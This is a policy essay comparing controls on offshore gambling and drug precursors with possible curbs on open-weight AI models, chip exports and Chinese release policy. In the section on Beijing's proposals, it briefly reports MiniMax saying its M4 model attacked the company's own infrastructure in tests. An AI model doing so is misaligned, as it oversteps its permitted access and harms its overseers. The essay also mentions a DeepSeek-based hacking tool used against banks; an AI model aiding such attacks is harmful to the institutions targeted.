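In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services, perhaps without meaning to, when it made a commitment on "other recreational services" in the 1990s. A country may break such a promise if necessary to protect public morals, and the Appellate Body accepted that argument for the American laws. But a country that uses this exception must not discriminate arbitrarily, and the United States lost on that point because another of its laws appeared to let domestic companies, but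 not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races.

Antigua gained little from winning its WTO case. The United States kept its laws and announced in 2007 that it would withdraw the commitment. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million, largely because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. Antigua bought too little from the United States for tariffs to hurt, so the WTO let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights up to that value instead.

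The case suggests that trade law would give a small host country little protection if the United States cut off its AI companies. A ban on Chinese models that left equivalent American ones alone would invite the same complaint of unequal treatment, but the United States would probably defend it on national security grounds, where WTO rules give governments more freedom. It is also unclear whether trade rules on services cover weights that a developer gives away.

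### Who left after the payments law of 2006

Prosecutors could arrest Cohen because he came home. They had less power over founders who stayed abroad, so Congress targeted payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) of 2006 forbade gambling businesses to accept payments for online bets that other laws already made illegal, but it did not make it a crime to place a bet. It also required regulators to write rules making banks and card companies block those payments. Banks did not have to comply with the rules until June 2010.

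Some firms left long before that. PartyGaming, which owned the largest poker site, announced it was leaving before the president signed the bill, although Americans provided 75 per cent of its revenue, according to InterGame's *Consolation in consolidation*. All the other publicly traded online gambling firms followed, and their shares lost $8 billion in value in one day, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker bets 105 million on return to U.S*. Large private firms such as PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed. Card Player, a poker magazine that openly supported them, reported that traffic had risen at nearly all the sites that stayed.

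The law applied equally to both groups, but a listed firm was easier to threaten because it had shareholders who could sell, auditors who had to sign its accounts, and directors who wanted to travel. That July, American officers had arrested the chief executive of one London-listed betting company at a Texas airport, and in September they had arrested the chairman of another in New York.

MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half* reports traffic figures from the research company Nielsen. American traffic to ten popular gambling sites fell by 56 per cent between September and October 2006. PartyPoker, PartyGaming's main site, lost 67 per cent of its audience and PokerStars lost 18 per cent, while Full Tilt gained 42 per cent. Full Tilt was much smaller, so the visitors it gained equalled only about 4 per cent of those PartyPoker lost. Many of the players who left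 these sites may not have stopped gambling, because one month was too short for many of them to choose another site, and some could have gone to sites that Nielsen did not list. September was also unusually busy for PartyPoker, and its October audience was about the same as a year earlier.

The 2006 law changed who supplied American players more than it reduced the supply. Over the next few years, much of the business went to the firms that had stayed in the American market, and PokerStars became the world's largest poker site. Batt (2021) writes that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until April 2011.

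The main difficulty for the remaining sites was moving money. Every card payment carries a code for the seller's type of business, so a bank can refuse payments with the code for gambling. Players could avoid this by paying an online wallet company, which then paid the site. In January 2007 American authorities arrested two founders of Neteller, the best-known of these companies among gamblers, and it stopped serving American gamblers. Poker sites then relied on processors willing to disguise the payments.

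### The indictments of April 2011

On 15 April 2011 the Justice Department revealed charges against the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, and seized the web addresses the sites used to serve Americans. Prosecutors accused the founders of bank fraud and money laundering as well as breaking the 2006 law. The indictment described payment processors that set up false online shops, some supposedly selling jewellery or golf balls, so that banks would not recognise the deposits as gambling. According to Card Player, the government also sought about $3 billion in penalties and forfeited revenue, and all three sites cut off American players.

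*The Market for Onlinepoker* estimates that before the indictments, 5.5 million people worldwide played online poker for money and the sites earned $3.6 billion a year from them. The United States was still the largest market, almost five years after Congress had tried to block the payments. Researchers at the Universität Hamburg recorded 4.6 million players in 2010 and 2.9 million in a later study, a fall of 37 per cent. They attribute the fall partly to the American closures, but other countries had also begun to restrict foreign poker sites, and sports betting was growing as an alternative.

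When Full Tilt collapsed, it could not return its players' deposits because it had spent their money. Under a 2012 settlement, PokerStars took over Full Tilt's assets and paid the US government $547 million. Part of that money compensated American players, most of whom waited until 2014 or later. Poker players have to trust a site with their money and need other people to play against, so losing the largest sites hurt the market more than losing many small ones would have.

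The indictments did not end offshore gambling. Smaller sites kept serving Americans, and Batt reports that illegal offshore gambling was still thriving in 2021. Getting the government to remove these competitors was a top priority for the legal gambling industry.

### How to count gambling that nobody reports

Several European governments tried a different response and gave licences to firms that had been serving their citizens from abroad. They judge the result by channelisation, the share of a country's gambling that takes place with licensed operators. If L is what players lose at licensed sites and U is what they lose at unlicensed ones,

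channelisation = L / (L + U).

Regulators know L from tax returns or operators' reports. Offshore firms do not report U, so someone has to estimate it, and small differences in channelisation can correspond to large differences in estimates of U.

Sweden opened its gambling market to licensed competition in 2019. Before then, operators with Swedish permission handled well under half of the gambling in the affected part of the market. The gambling regulator's latest report, *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (Spelinspektionen, 2026), puts channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, at 84 per cent in 2025, down from 85 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2023. The 2025 figure was 96 per cent for betting and 81 per cent for online casinos.

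The figure of 84 per cent is the average of two estimates. The first, 89 per cent, came from a survey of 6,744 adults, in which people who had gambled reported where they last played and how much they staked. The second, 78 per cent, was based on visits to licensed and unlicensed websites. Spelinspektionen calculated how much licensed sites earn per visit and assumed that unlicensed sites earn the same.

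Licensed firms in the competitive part of the Swedish market won 18.7 billion kronor from players in 2025. Unlicensed sites won about 2.3 billion if channelisation was 89 per cent, or about 5.3 billion if it was 78 per cent, so an 11-point difference in channelisation more than doubles the estimated size of the illegal market. If unlicensed sites earn twice as much per visit as licensed ones, the traffic method would give 64 per cent instead of 78.

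The survey, by contrast, overstates channelisation if the heaviest gamblers prefer unlicensed sites, because it gives them too little weight. It records only the last time each person played, not how often they play, and it leaves out the largest 1 per cent of stakes to avoid errors. Many players also do not know whether a site has a licence.

The traffic estimate also depends on which sites count as gambling. Some websites let people bet with virtual items from video games, known as skins. Spelinspektionen excludes these sites because many visitors come to trade items or read news. Including them would lower the licensed share of visits from 73 to 61 per cent.

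Swedish industry groups use similar surveys and traffic data but make different assumptions, which Spelinspektionen says strongly affect the results. Licensed operators benefit from a low channelisation figure because it supports their case for lower taxes, looser rules and action against unlicensed rivals. A regulator may prefer a high figure because channelisation measures its success. These motives don't show which estimate is right, but a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

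### Licensed markets in the Netherlands and Ontario

The Netherlands opened its market to licensed online casinos and betting in October 2021. The Dutch regulator Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025, 91 per cent of players used only licensed sites, and 95 per cent used them at least some of the time. But licensed sites received only 53 per cent of the money that players lost.

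The regulator's explanation is that people on illegal sites lose much more. Its figures put licensed sites' winnings at about €100 million a month from roughly 500,000 players, or €200 each. If that was 53 per cent of all online losses, illegal sites won nearly €90 million a month from about 50,000 players, or almost €1,800 each. Heavy gamblers may well explain part of the difference, especially since the Netherlands introduced limits on licensed play in October 2024.

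But the two halves of the calculation come from different sources. The number of players comes from a panel of about 6,000 people who let a research company record their internet use. Only about 300 of them gambled online, so the estimate for illegal sites may rest on some 30 people. People who gamble illegally may also be less willing to install tracking software. The money estimate is based on how often people search for each operator on Google. The regulator removed three operators from the data because their search volumes rose and fell so implausibly that it suspected manipulation.

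*Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports a newer, higher estimate, which the regulator made in October. It puts licensed operators' share of revenue at about 59 per cent in 2025, up from 54 per cent in 2024. But licensed online revenue fell by 18.5 per cent that year, partly because of the play limits and a tax rise, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026). If both figures cover the same market, illegal revenue must have fallen by about a third. The spring report had shown it growing steadily, so even the direction of change is uncertain.

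Ontario, the Canadian province, opened its market to private operators in April 2022. Officials had estimated that about 70 per cent of online gambling spending went to unregulated sites. In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the province's gambling bodies, about 84 per cent of people who had recently gambled online had used a regulated site. Some may also have used unregulated sites. The figure counts people rather than spending, so it is more comparable to the Dutch figure of 95 per cent than to those of 53 or 59 per cent.

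| Market | Period | What the estimate measures | Licensed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2025 | Stakes, from a survey | 89% |
| Sweden | 2025 | Revenue, from web traffic | 78% |
| Netherlands | Late 2025 | Players | 91% or 95% |
| Netherlands | Late 2025 | Revenue, spring estimate | 53% |
| Netherlands | 2025 | Revenue, October estimate | 59% |
| Ontario | 2025 | Players, from a survey | 84% |

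Licensing brought back much more business than the American prosecutions did, but part of the improvement is reclassification. When a foreign site with a million customers gets a licence, all their play is counted as licensed instead of unlicensed, without anyone changing what they do. The government gains tax revenue and some control over the site, which can matter a great deal, but it has not necessarily reduced gambling.

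### Why fines rarely reach an offshore casino

Some firms operate without a licence because they do not want one or could not get one. In October 2026 the Dutch regulator imposed a record €37 million fine on a company that ran a dozen unlicensed casinos and says it is registered in Costa Rica (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Gambling regulator hits illegal casino with record €37m fine*). Inspectors had been able to open accounts and gamble from the Netherlands. The regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, says that fines on illegal operators are hardly ever collected (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*). A month earlier he had called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator could defeat a cross-border black market (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*).

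Swedish traffic data support his pessimism. Spelinspektionen has identified 2,186 websites without a Swedish licence, of which 334 belong to companies it has banned from serving Sweden. Those companies still received 10 per cent of all visits to gambling sites, which was more than a third of visits to unlicensed ones.

Regulators can put more pressure on the companies that help an offshore site operate. ATG, a licensed Swedish betting company with an interest in tougher enforcement, examined the 20 most-visited unlicensed sites. It found that 14 used the same software suppliers as licensed operators and eight offered direct transactions with Swedish banks, according to Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden*. A supplier that also earns money from licensed firms has something to lose in Sweden, as PartyGaming's directors had in the United States.

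Some customers are particularly hard to bring back to licensed sites. When Swedes who had last played on an unlicensed site were asked why, the most common specific reason was that they had excluded themselves from licensed gambling through the national register. Only 53 people answered the question, and 13 per cent gave this reason, so the estimate is imprecise. But it makes sense that some of the people the register was meant to protect would gamble on unlicensed sites instead.

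### Bans in Australia and India

Australia has prohibited companies from offering online casino games to its residents since 2001, though authorities seldom enforced the law against foreign sites. A 2017 amendment tightened the ban on unlicensed services and let the communications regulator seek civil penalties instead of relying on the police. The regulator could also report offenders to foreign licensing authorities and have company directors placed on a border watch list. PokerStars left the Australian market that September, as the law took effect, and several other large poker sites also left that year.

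In November 2019 the regulator began asking internet providers to block illegal gambling sites. By 2025 it had blocked more than 1,000 and reported that about 220 services had left Australia since 2017. The departures are better evidence of success than the blocks because a firm that leaves gives up revenue. A blocked site can reopen at a slightly different address, and customers can often get around a block by changing a computer setting. Neither count shows how much offshore gambling stopped, because a few remaining sites could have taken most of the customers. Estimates of Australians' offshore spending come mainly from industry consultants and vary too widely to settle this.

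India went further in August 2025, when Parliament banned online games played for money, whether of skill or chance. Anyone who offers the games faces up to three years in prison, and banks are forbidden to process payments for them, but the law does not punish players. Large Indian companies stopped their paid games within days. Dream11, which ran fantasy cricket contests, lost about 95 per cent of its revenue, according to its chief executive.

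In late 2026, it was still uncertain how many of these players had moved offshore. The domestic companies' losses reflect only the change in legal supply. Foreign betting sites had Indian customers well before the ban, and the government ordered blocks on about 1,400 gambling sites and apps between 2022 and early 2025. Indian gaming companies predicted that a ban would send players to foreign sites, but they were trying to save their own businesses.

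The shift may be smaller than they predicted, because a foreign casino is a poor replacement for a fantasy cricket contest with millions of entrants, and Indians usually pay through a domestic system that the government can monitor. But unlike Norway's removal of slot machines, the law left no legal version of these games, so anyone who still wanted to play for money had to look for an illegal one.

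### One download or many deposits

A betting site needs a lasting relationship with each customer. The customer opens an account, deposits money, returns to place bets and expects the site to pay when he wins. Each contact gives the government another chance to interfere. Suppose that every time a customer tries to make a deposit, there is a 2 per cent chance that a block or a refused payment makes him give up for good. After n attempts, the share of customers who remain is

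0.98^n.

If a restriction has a 2 per cent chance of permanently stopping a gambler at each deposit, only 35 per cent of customers who deposit once a week will remain after 52 weeks. If it has the same chance of stopping someone from downloading model weights, 98 per cent will succeed, and after that they need nothing more from the supplier. The calculation exaggerates the effect on gambling, because some customers are far more determined than others and the least determined leave first, but the difference between a single download and repeated deposits is still large.

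The controls that did the most damage to gambling firms would also fail against free weights. UIGEA restricted payments, and downloading free weights involves none. Users do not have to trust a foreign developer to return their money, though they do have to trust that the file is genuine and safe. They also do not need other users the way poker players need opponents.

Users who want the best models do have to keep downloading new ones, perhaps every three months, because the OpenRouter data showed that leading models lose ground to newer ones within months. If each of those four downloads a year carried the same 2 per cent risk, 92 per cent of users would remain after a year. A government would have more chances to intervene than with a single download, but far fewer than with weekly deposits. It would have no further chances with users who are content with an old model, because they don't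 need to download another.

A company that hosts open-weight models for customers is much more like a betting site. Its customers have accounts, send requests every day and usually pay every month. If Moonshot sold access from Beijing to a banned model, the United States could tell banks to refuse the payments and internet providers to block the address. American firms that had built the service into their products would notice every interruption and have good reason to leave.

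But blocking one host might achieve less than closing PokerStars did. Any company with enough computing power can host the same open-weight model, and customers can usually switch hosts with a small change to their software. They can also test the answers immediately, while a gambler may not learn that a casino is dishonest until he tries to withdraw his winnings. New foreign hosts could therefore win customers faster than new casinos can, if customers were willing to send them data and could find a way to pay.

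Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would probably comply with a ban on hosting or releasing open-weight models as quickly as PartyGaming left the American market after UIGEA in 2006, because they have publicly traded shares, American staff and government customers. The remaining suppliers would be those with the least to lose in the United States, including foreign companies and anonymous volunteers. American users would then get their open-weight models from suppliers over whom the government had less influence.

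## Control at the source: chemicals, chips and a small number of developers

Governments tried to stop offshore gambling by cutting foreign firms off from their customers, but they can sometimes restrict production instead. This is easier when few people can make the product, because governments have fewer producers to find and persuade, and nobody can quickly replace one who stops. Coca and opium poppies are hard to control this way. When Peru and Bolivia grew less coca in the 1990s, farmers in Colombia planted more. Other drugs depend on chemicals that only a few factories produce, and their history is a better guide to restricting AI models that only a few companies can train.

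### The factories behind Quaaludes

Quaalude was a brand of sleeping pill whose active ingredient was methaqualone. American doctors began prescribing it in the mid-1960s, and by the late 1970s teenagers were taking it with alcohol to get high. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* reports that by 1981 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked its use second only to marijuana, and estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of world production went into the illegal trade. Some users got real pills through "stress clinics", where doctors wrote prescriptions for about $100 in cash. Others bought counterfeits, many from South America.

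Gene Haislip, the DEA's third-ranking official, wanted to know where counterfeiters got their methaqualone powder. The news site Domino Theory tells the story from his unpublished memoir. In 1980 customs officers in the Colombian port of Barranquilla seized four tonnes of the drug that a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state company. A month later they seized more than 750 kilograms from China. Hungary was the world's largest producer of methaqualone, although Hungarians did not use it. Haislip went to Budapest in January 1981, and within days his hosts told him that Hungary would stop making it.

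China took almost two years longer. Its production had risen from 4 tonnes in 1979 to 36 tonnes in 1980, all for export to Germany. Diplomatic cables achieved nothing, so in March 1982 Haislip wrote a memorandum about the Chinese supply for the DEA's press officer, and it soon reached a well-known newspaper columnist. After the story appeared in the national press, the Chinese ambassador began to enquire about it in Washington. On 18 October 1982 China announced restrictions on exports. By early 1983 American deaths and injuries from the drug were falling steeply, and a year later the drug had almost disappeared from the United States.

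Haislip had an obvious reason to credit his own campaign, but the decline had other possible causes. According to Frontline, doctors had already begun to prescribe other sleeping pills because Quaalude had such a bad reputation. Congress also banned the prescription version, which only one company made, but not until 1984, after most of the decline. Griffin and Spillane (2022), in *Revisiting Methaqualone*, dispute that the episode was a regulatory success. They argue that regulators concentrated on one drug and neglected others that could do as much harm or more. Their objection is about substitutes and does not refute the claim about supply. The campaign ended the American trade, but illegal producers in South Africa and India still make methaqualone.

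The campaign's great advantage was that hardly anyone with influence needed methaqualone. Hungary gave up some export income, and patients had other sleeping pills.

### How quickly methamphetamine came back

The DEA expected to defeat methamphetamine the same way, because its main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, also came from a few large manufacturers. But drug companies put these chemicals in cold medicines that millions of people bought legally, so no government was going to stop their production. The DEA instead had to look for the sellers who supplied illegal laboratories.

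In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two suppliers that had provided perhaps half of the precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions for amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, admissions to drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The paper found no sign of a large fall in property or violent crime.

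The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and admissions took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

Reuter and Caulkins had found mixed evidence on the same event in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003). The national price series they used showed no increase in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia's data came from California, where the drug was more common. Other figures support an effect. Among men arrested in San Diego, the share who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. Emergency-room reports of the drug fell by 31 per cent nationally in the year after the intervention, while reports of other drugs rose slightly.

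Reuter and Caulkins also point out that the benefit depends on how long the effect lasts as well as on its size at the peak. Suppose admissions halve at once and then recover in a straight line over 18 months. The number avoided is

½ × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 months' worth of ordinary admissions.

A permanent fall of 10 per cent would avoid the same number in just under four years, and would go on avoiding more.

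Producers sometimes take longer to recover. In 2006 the United States tightened its control of potassium permanganate, a chemical used in refining cocaine. The price of cocaine in American seizures then doubled, and it had barely come back down by April 2011. Mexico began its military campaign against the cartels in the same period, so the chemical control may not have caused the whole increase.

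Controlling precursors seems to do least where many people make the drug in small amounts. Small producers dominated the methamphetamine market in the Czech Republic, and *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear reduction in poisonings there after the government regulated precursors. Organised and foreign criminal groups took a larger part in the trade, presumably because they were better at smuggling the chemicals.

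### Did Chinese controls cause a fentanyl shortage?

Until 2019, Chinese suppliers mostly sent fentanyl abroad as a finished drug. China then banned those exports. American prices rose and deaths fell for several months, according to Domino Theory, but traffickers soon began shipping precursors to Mexico and making the fentanyl there.

A much larger fall in deaths began in 2023. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports 79,002 American deaths involving opioids that year, 53,772 in 2024, and a further decline in early figures for 2025. Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that fentanyl became scarce, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The University of Maryland, where several of them work, was less cautious in its summary, calling restrictions on precursors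 in China the most likely reason.

Their evidence includes a fall in the purity of fentanyl powder in DEA samples, from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent at the end of 2024. Reddit posts about fentanyl shortages rose by 1,400 per cent within months in late 2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, which has very different drug policies but depends on the same Chinese chemicals.

The timing of the fall in American overdose deaths fits Chinese action only loosely. Deaths had already been falling for several months when Beijing warned its chemical companies about precursors, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. But Chinese sellers had come under pressure earlier. In June 2023 the US Justice Department announced charges against Chinese chemical makers, and the data firm Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency payments to Chinese precursor sellers began to drop that month.

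Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested region by region whether fentanyl purity drives overdose deaths, in which case deaths should rise when purity rises. Between July 2022 and September 2023 measured purity doubled, yet deaths fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. Purity and deaths both fell in every region over the following year, but many other things were changing then too. Deaths were more closely correlated with inflation and consumer confidence, which have no direct effect on overdoses, than with purity.

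Dasgupta and colleagues think the DEA's purity figures were distorted because the agency told its laboratories in 2023 and 2024 to concentrate on large wholesale samples, which are purer. If so, the apparent doubling of purity may not have happened on the street, and it is weak evidence against a shortage. The case for a shortage is less affected, because the Reddit posts and the lower fentanyl levels in urine tests of people entering methadone treatment don't depend on the DEA's samples.

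Other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths remain plausible. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* emphasises that fewer people were using opioids. The estimated number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and opioid prescribing continued to fall after that. Dasgupta and colleagues add treatment, changes in users' behaviour and recovery from the pandemic. A shortage probably explains some of the fall in deaths, but it is less certain that Beijing caused the shortage. Any effect Beijing did have could disappear once producers change their methods, as happened after the 2019 ban.

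### Few developers, but one is enough

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers seldom publish the cost, but a rough calculation gives an idea of it. Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. A cluster of 36,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in

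10^26 / (36,000 × 0.4 × 2 × 10^15) ≈ 3.5 million seconds,

or about 40 days. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Experiments, failed runs, data and salaries come on top of that.

Many companies could raise $140 million, but far fewer have the chips and the experienced staff. No official count exists, but a generous list would probably have fewer than 20 companies, nearly all American or Chinese. The American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. The industry is extremely concentrated by the standards of the drug trade, and resembles methaqualone manufacturing more than coca growing.

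A developer can move a training run abroad by renting a cluster there, which is easier than moving a chemical factory. But the cluster has to exist already, and unlike a poppy field, it needs a large building and as much electricity as a small town.

However, concentration helps less with a product that anyone can copy. The supply of a drug is the sum of what all its producers make,

X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n.

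If ten equal factories make the powder and nine close, supply falls by 90 per cent until the tenth can expand. With open weights, everyone can download the same file, so the ability available to users depends on the best model that anyone publishes,

A = max(a_1, a_2, …, a_n).

If nine of ten equally good developers stop publishing, A stays the same, because the tenth can serve the other nine's users without building anything.

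The effect of a release ban depends heavily on which country's developers it binds. In the ranking that the House committees cited, six Chinese models stood above the best American open-weight model, so a ban that bound only American developers would leave A unchanged. If only the Chinese developers stopped releasing models, the best new open-weight model would be as good as the best American one.

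Persuading every developer separately would be difficult. If six developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agreed would be only 53 per cent. But the six Chinese companies are subject to one government, which could bind them all. For most of the strongest models, only two governments would have to agree, compared with the four whose countries had factories making methaqualone powder.

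### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department already put one of these companies, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu still released an open-weight model in 2026. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released until then.

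The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy and affects what it can publish only indirectly. It may have slowed the company by making chips harder to get, though nobody can say how good the model would have been otherwise. But a foreign developer that gives its weights away is even harder to threaten than an offshore casino.

Adding companies to the list also risks harming diplomatic relations. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a US government committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. By June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it did not want to increase tension with Beijing.

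American control over a closed American model is far stronger. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have achieved very little. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

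### What Beijing has considered and proposed

China's government has its own reasons to restrict AI exports. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times in July, describes talks led by the commerce ministry between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said participants discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and that the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence.

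At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay private or within China, which would amount to a release ban.

The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of controlled exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the thresholds from an account linked to the state broadcaster: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ability among the world's top ten. A new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would qualify on size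 alone.

But the draft would give open-source technology an automatic licence and would not cover technology that is already public. Companies could still sell access to their models through apps and websites. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly. Lawyers who took part in the consultations said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

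Like the American export rule of January 2025, the Chinese draft would control the transfer of private weights and leave published ones largely unrestricted. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Companies have had to register some transfers since October, so officials will at least know what is about to leave the country, and they could later replace the automatic licence with a review. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data", so it is unclear whether the licence would help developers of such models.

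Some Chinese companies have since become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a December article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the release of their most advanced models' weights. MiniMax said that its new M4 model had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure in tests. It withheld some abilities from the public version and planned to offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its strongest models. It is hard to tell how much of this was voluntary, because Chinese companies have good reason to act before officials order them to.

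Other pressures favour continued release. The House committees say that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. A government that wants foreigners to depend on Chinese models must give them access to those models.

### What joint restraint would change

If the American and Chinese governments both stopped the release of open-weight models above some level of ability, any new one above that level would have to come from a third country. A developer in France or the Gulf might try to build one, but it would need thousands of advanced chips, and the United States has a good deal of influence over who gets those. A ban would then face conditions similar to those of the methaqualone campaign.

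An open breach would be obvious because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, whereas Haislip needed seized barrels to prove where the powder came from. But detection would come too late to prevent the harm, since people would already be copying the file. An anonymous leak would be just as permanent and harder to trace, so both governments would also have to make sure developers protected their unpublished weights from thieves and disloyal staff.

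The interests of the United States and China may be closer on AI than on drugs. Peter Reuter told Domino Theory that fentanyl is a very important issue for the United States but very unimportant for China, which reports no domestic fentanyl problem. Cyberattacks threaten both countries. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A criminal could use the same tool on a Chinese bank. China's commerce ministry cited AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves as one reason for its October draft.

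In September 2026, the countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. By early December, they had not announced a joint limit on open weights. Each may also suspect that the other would use such a limit to protect its own companies, and each government might keep the strongest attack tools for itself even if they agreed to limit them.

### Chips as the precursor

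Without an agreement, the United States can still try to restrict the chips that every developer needs. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants tighter controls, but its April 2026 report describes both successes and failures of American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Control at the source has worked most clearly where there is only one supplier. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips. The American and Dutch governments have kept these machines out of China since 2019, and China still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity. US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Controls on the previous generation of machines were looser, and China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 per cent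 in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

Chinese firms can also buy some good chips legally. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. More than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms.

Other companies have used chips outside China. The committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. On the assumptions above, that cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days. The export rules in force in April controlled where chips went, but did not stop Chinese firms from renting them remotely. A US rule of 19 November 2026 now addresses this gap.

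Smuggling is harder to measure because, like illegal drinking, it is hidden. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because prosecutions reveal only the schemes that failed. In one case, American prosecutors accused two Chinese nationals of sending restricted chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China, with at least 21 shipments passing through Singapore and Malaysia.

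If the middle estimate is about right and smuggling has not grown much, licensed H200 sales could supply more chips than smuggling does. The licensing decision would then matter at least as much as policing. A sudden rise in smuggling could reverse this, and would be most likely after Washington refused licences, because buyers would then pay smugglers more.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish what happened in a single case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He said this broke American export rules (Stan 2026, *White House*). The two claims may differ in law. Buying restricted servers would be a violation, but renting time on someone else's might not have been, if the committee described the rules correctly.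 Kratsios also said only that the chips in Thailand were "likely" used to train Moonshot's models, so it is not certain that they trained K3.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the remedy, arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia earns money when more people run open models, whoever trained them, and it wants to sell more chips to China. His position is still reasonable for someone who thinks that controls mainly encourage China to build its own chips. The committee replies, in effect, that China intends to do so anyway, and that American sales help it in the meantime.

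A methamphetamine laboratory uses up its ephedrine and soon needs more, so an interruption in supply affects production within weeks. A chip, by contrast, lasts for years and can train many models, so cutting off new chips would slow Chinese developers gradually, as their stock became older and smaller than their rivals'. It would also slow their scientific work and their development of closed models, because chip controls apply whether or not a developer plans to publish a model's weights.

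A shortage of chips has encouraged Chinese developers to economise. The committee says that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on models that need less computing power. If better methods halved the cost of reaching a given ability every year, a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $9 million in four years. Far more organisations could afford it, and the control would have to cover many more chips. Any given level of ability will therefore probably not stay confined to a few developers.

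### Distillation as a second route

Developers can also save computing power by training a model on a rival model's answers, a method called distillation, but they still need a capable base model and the chips to train it.

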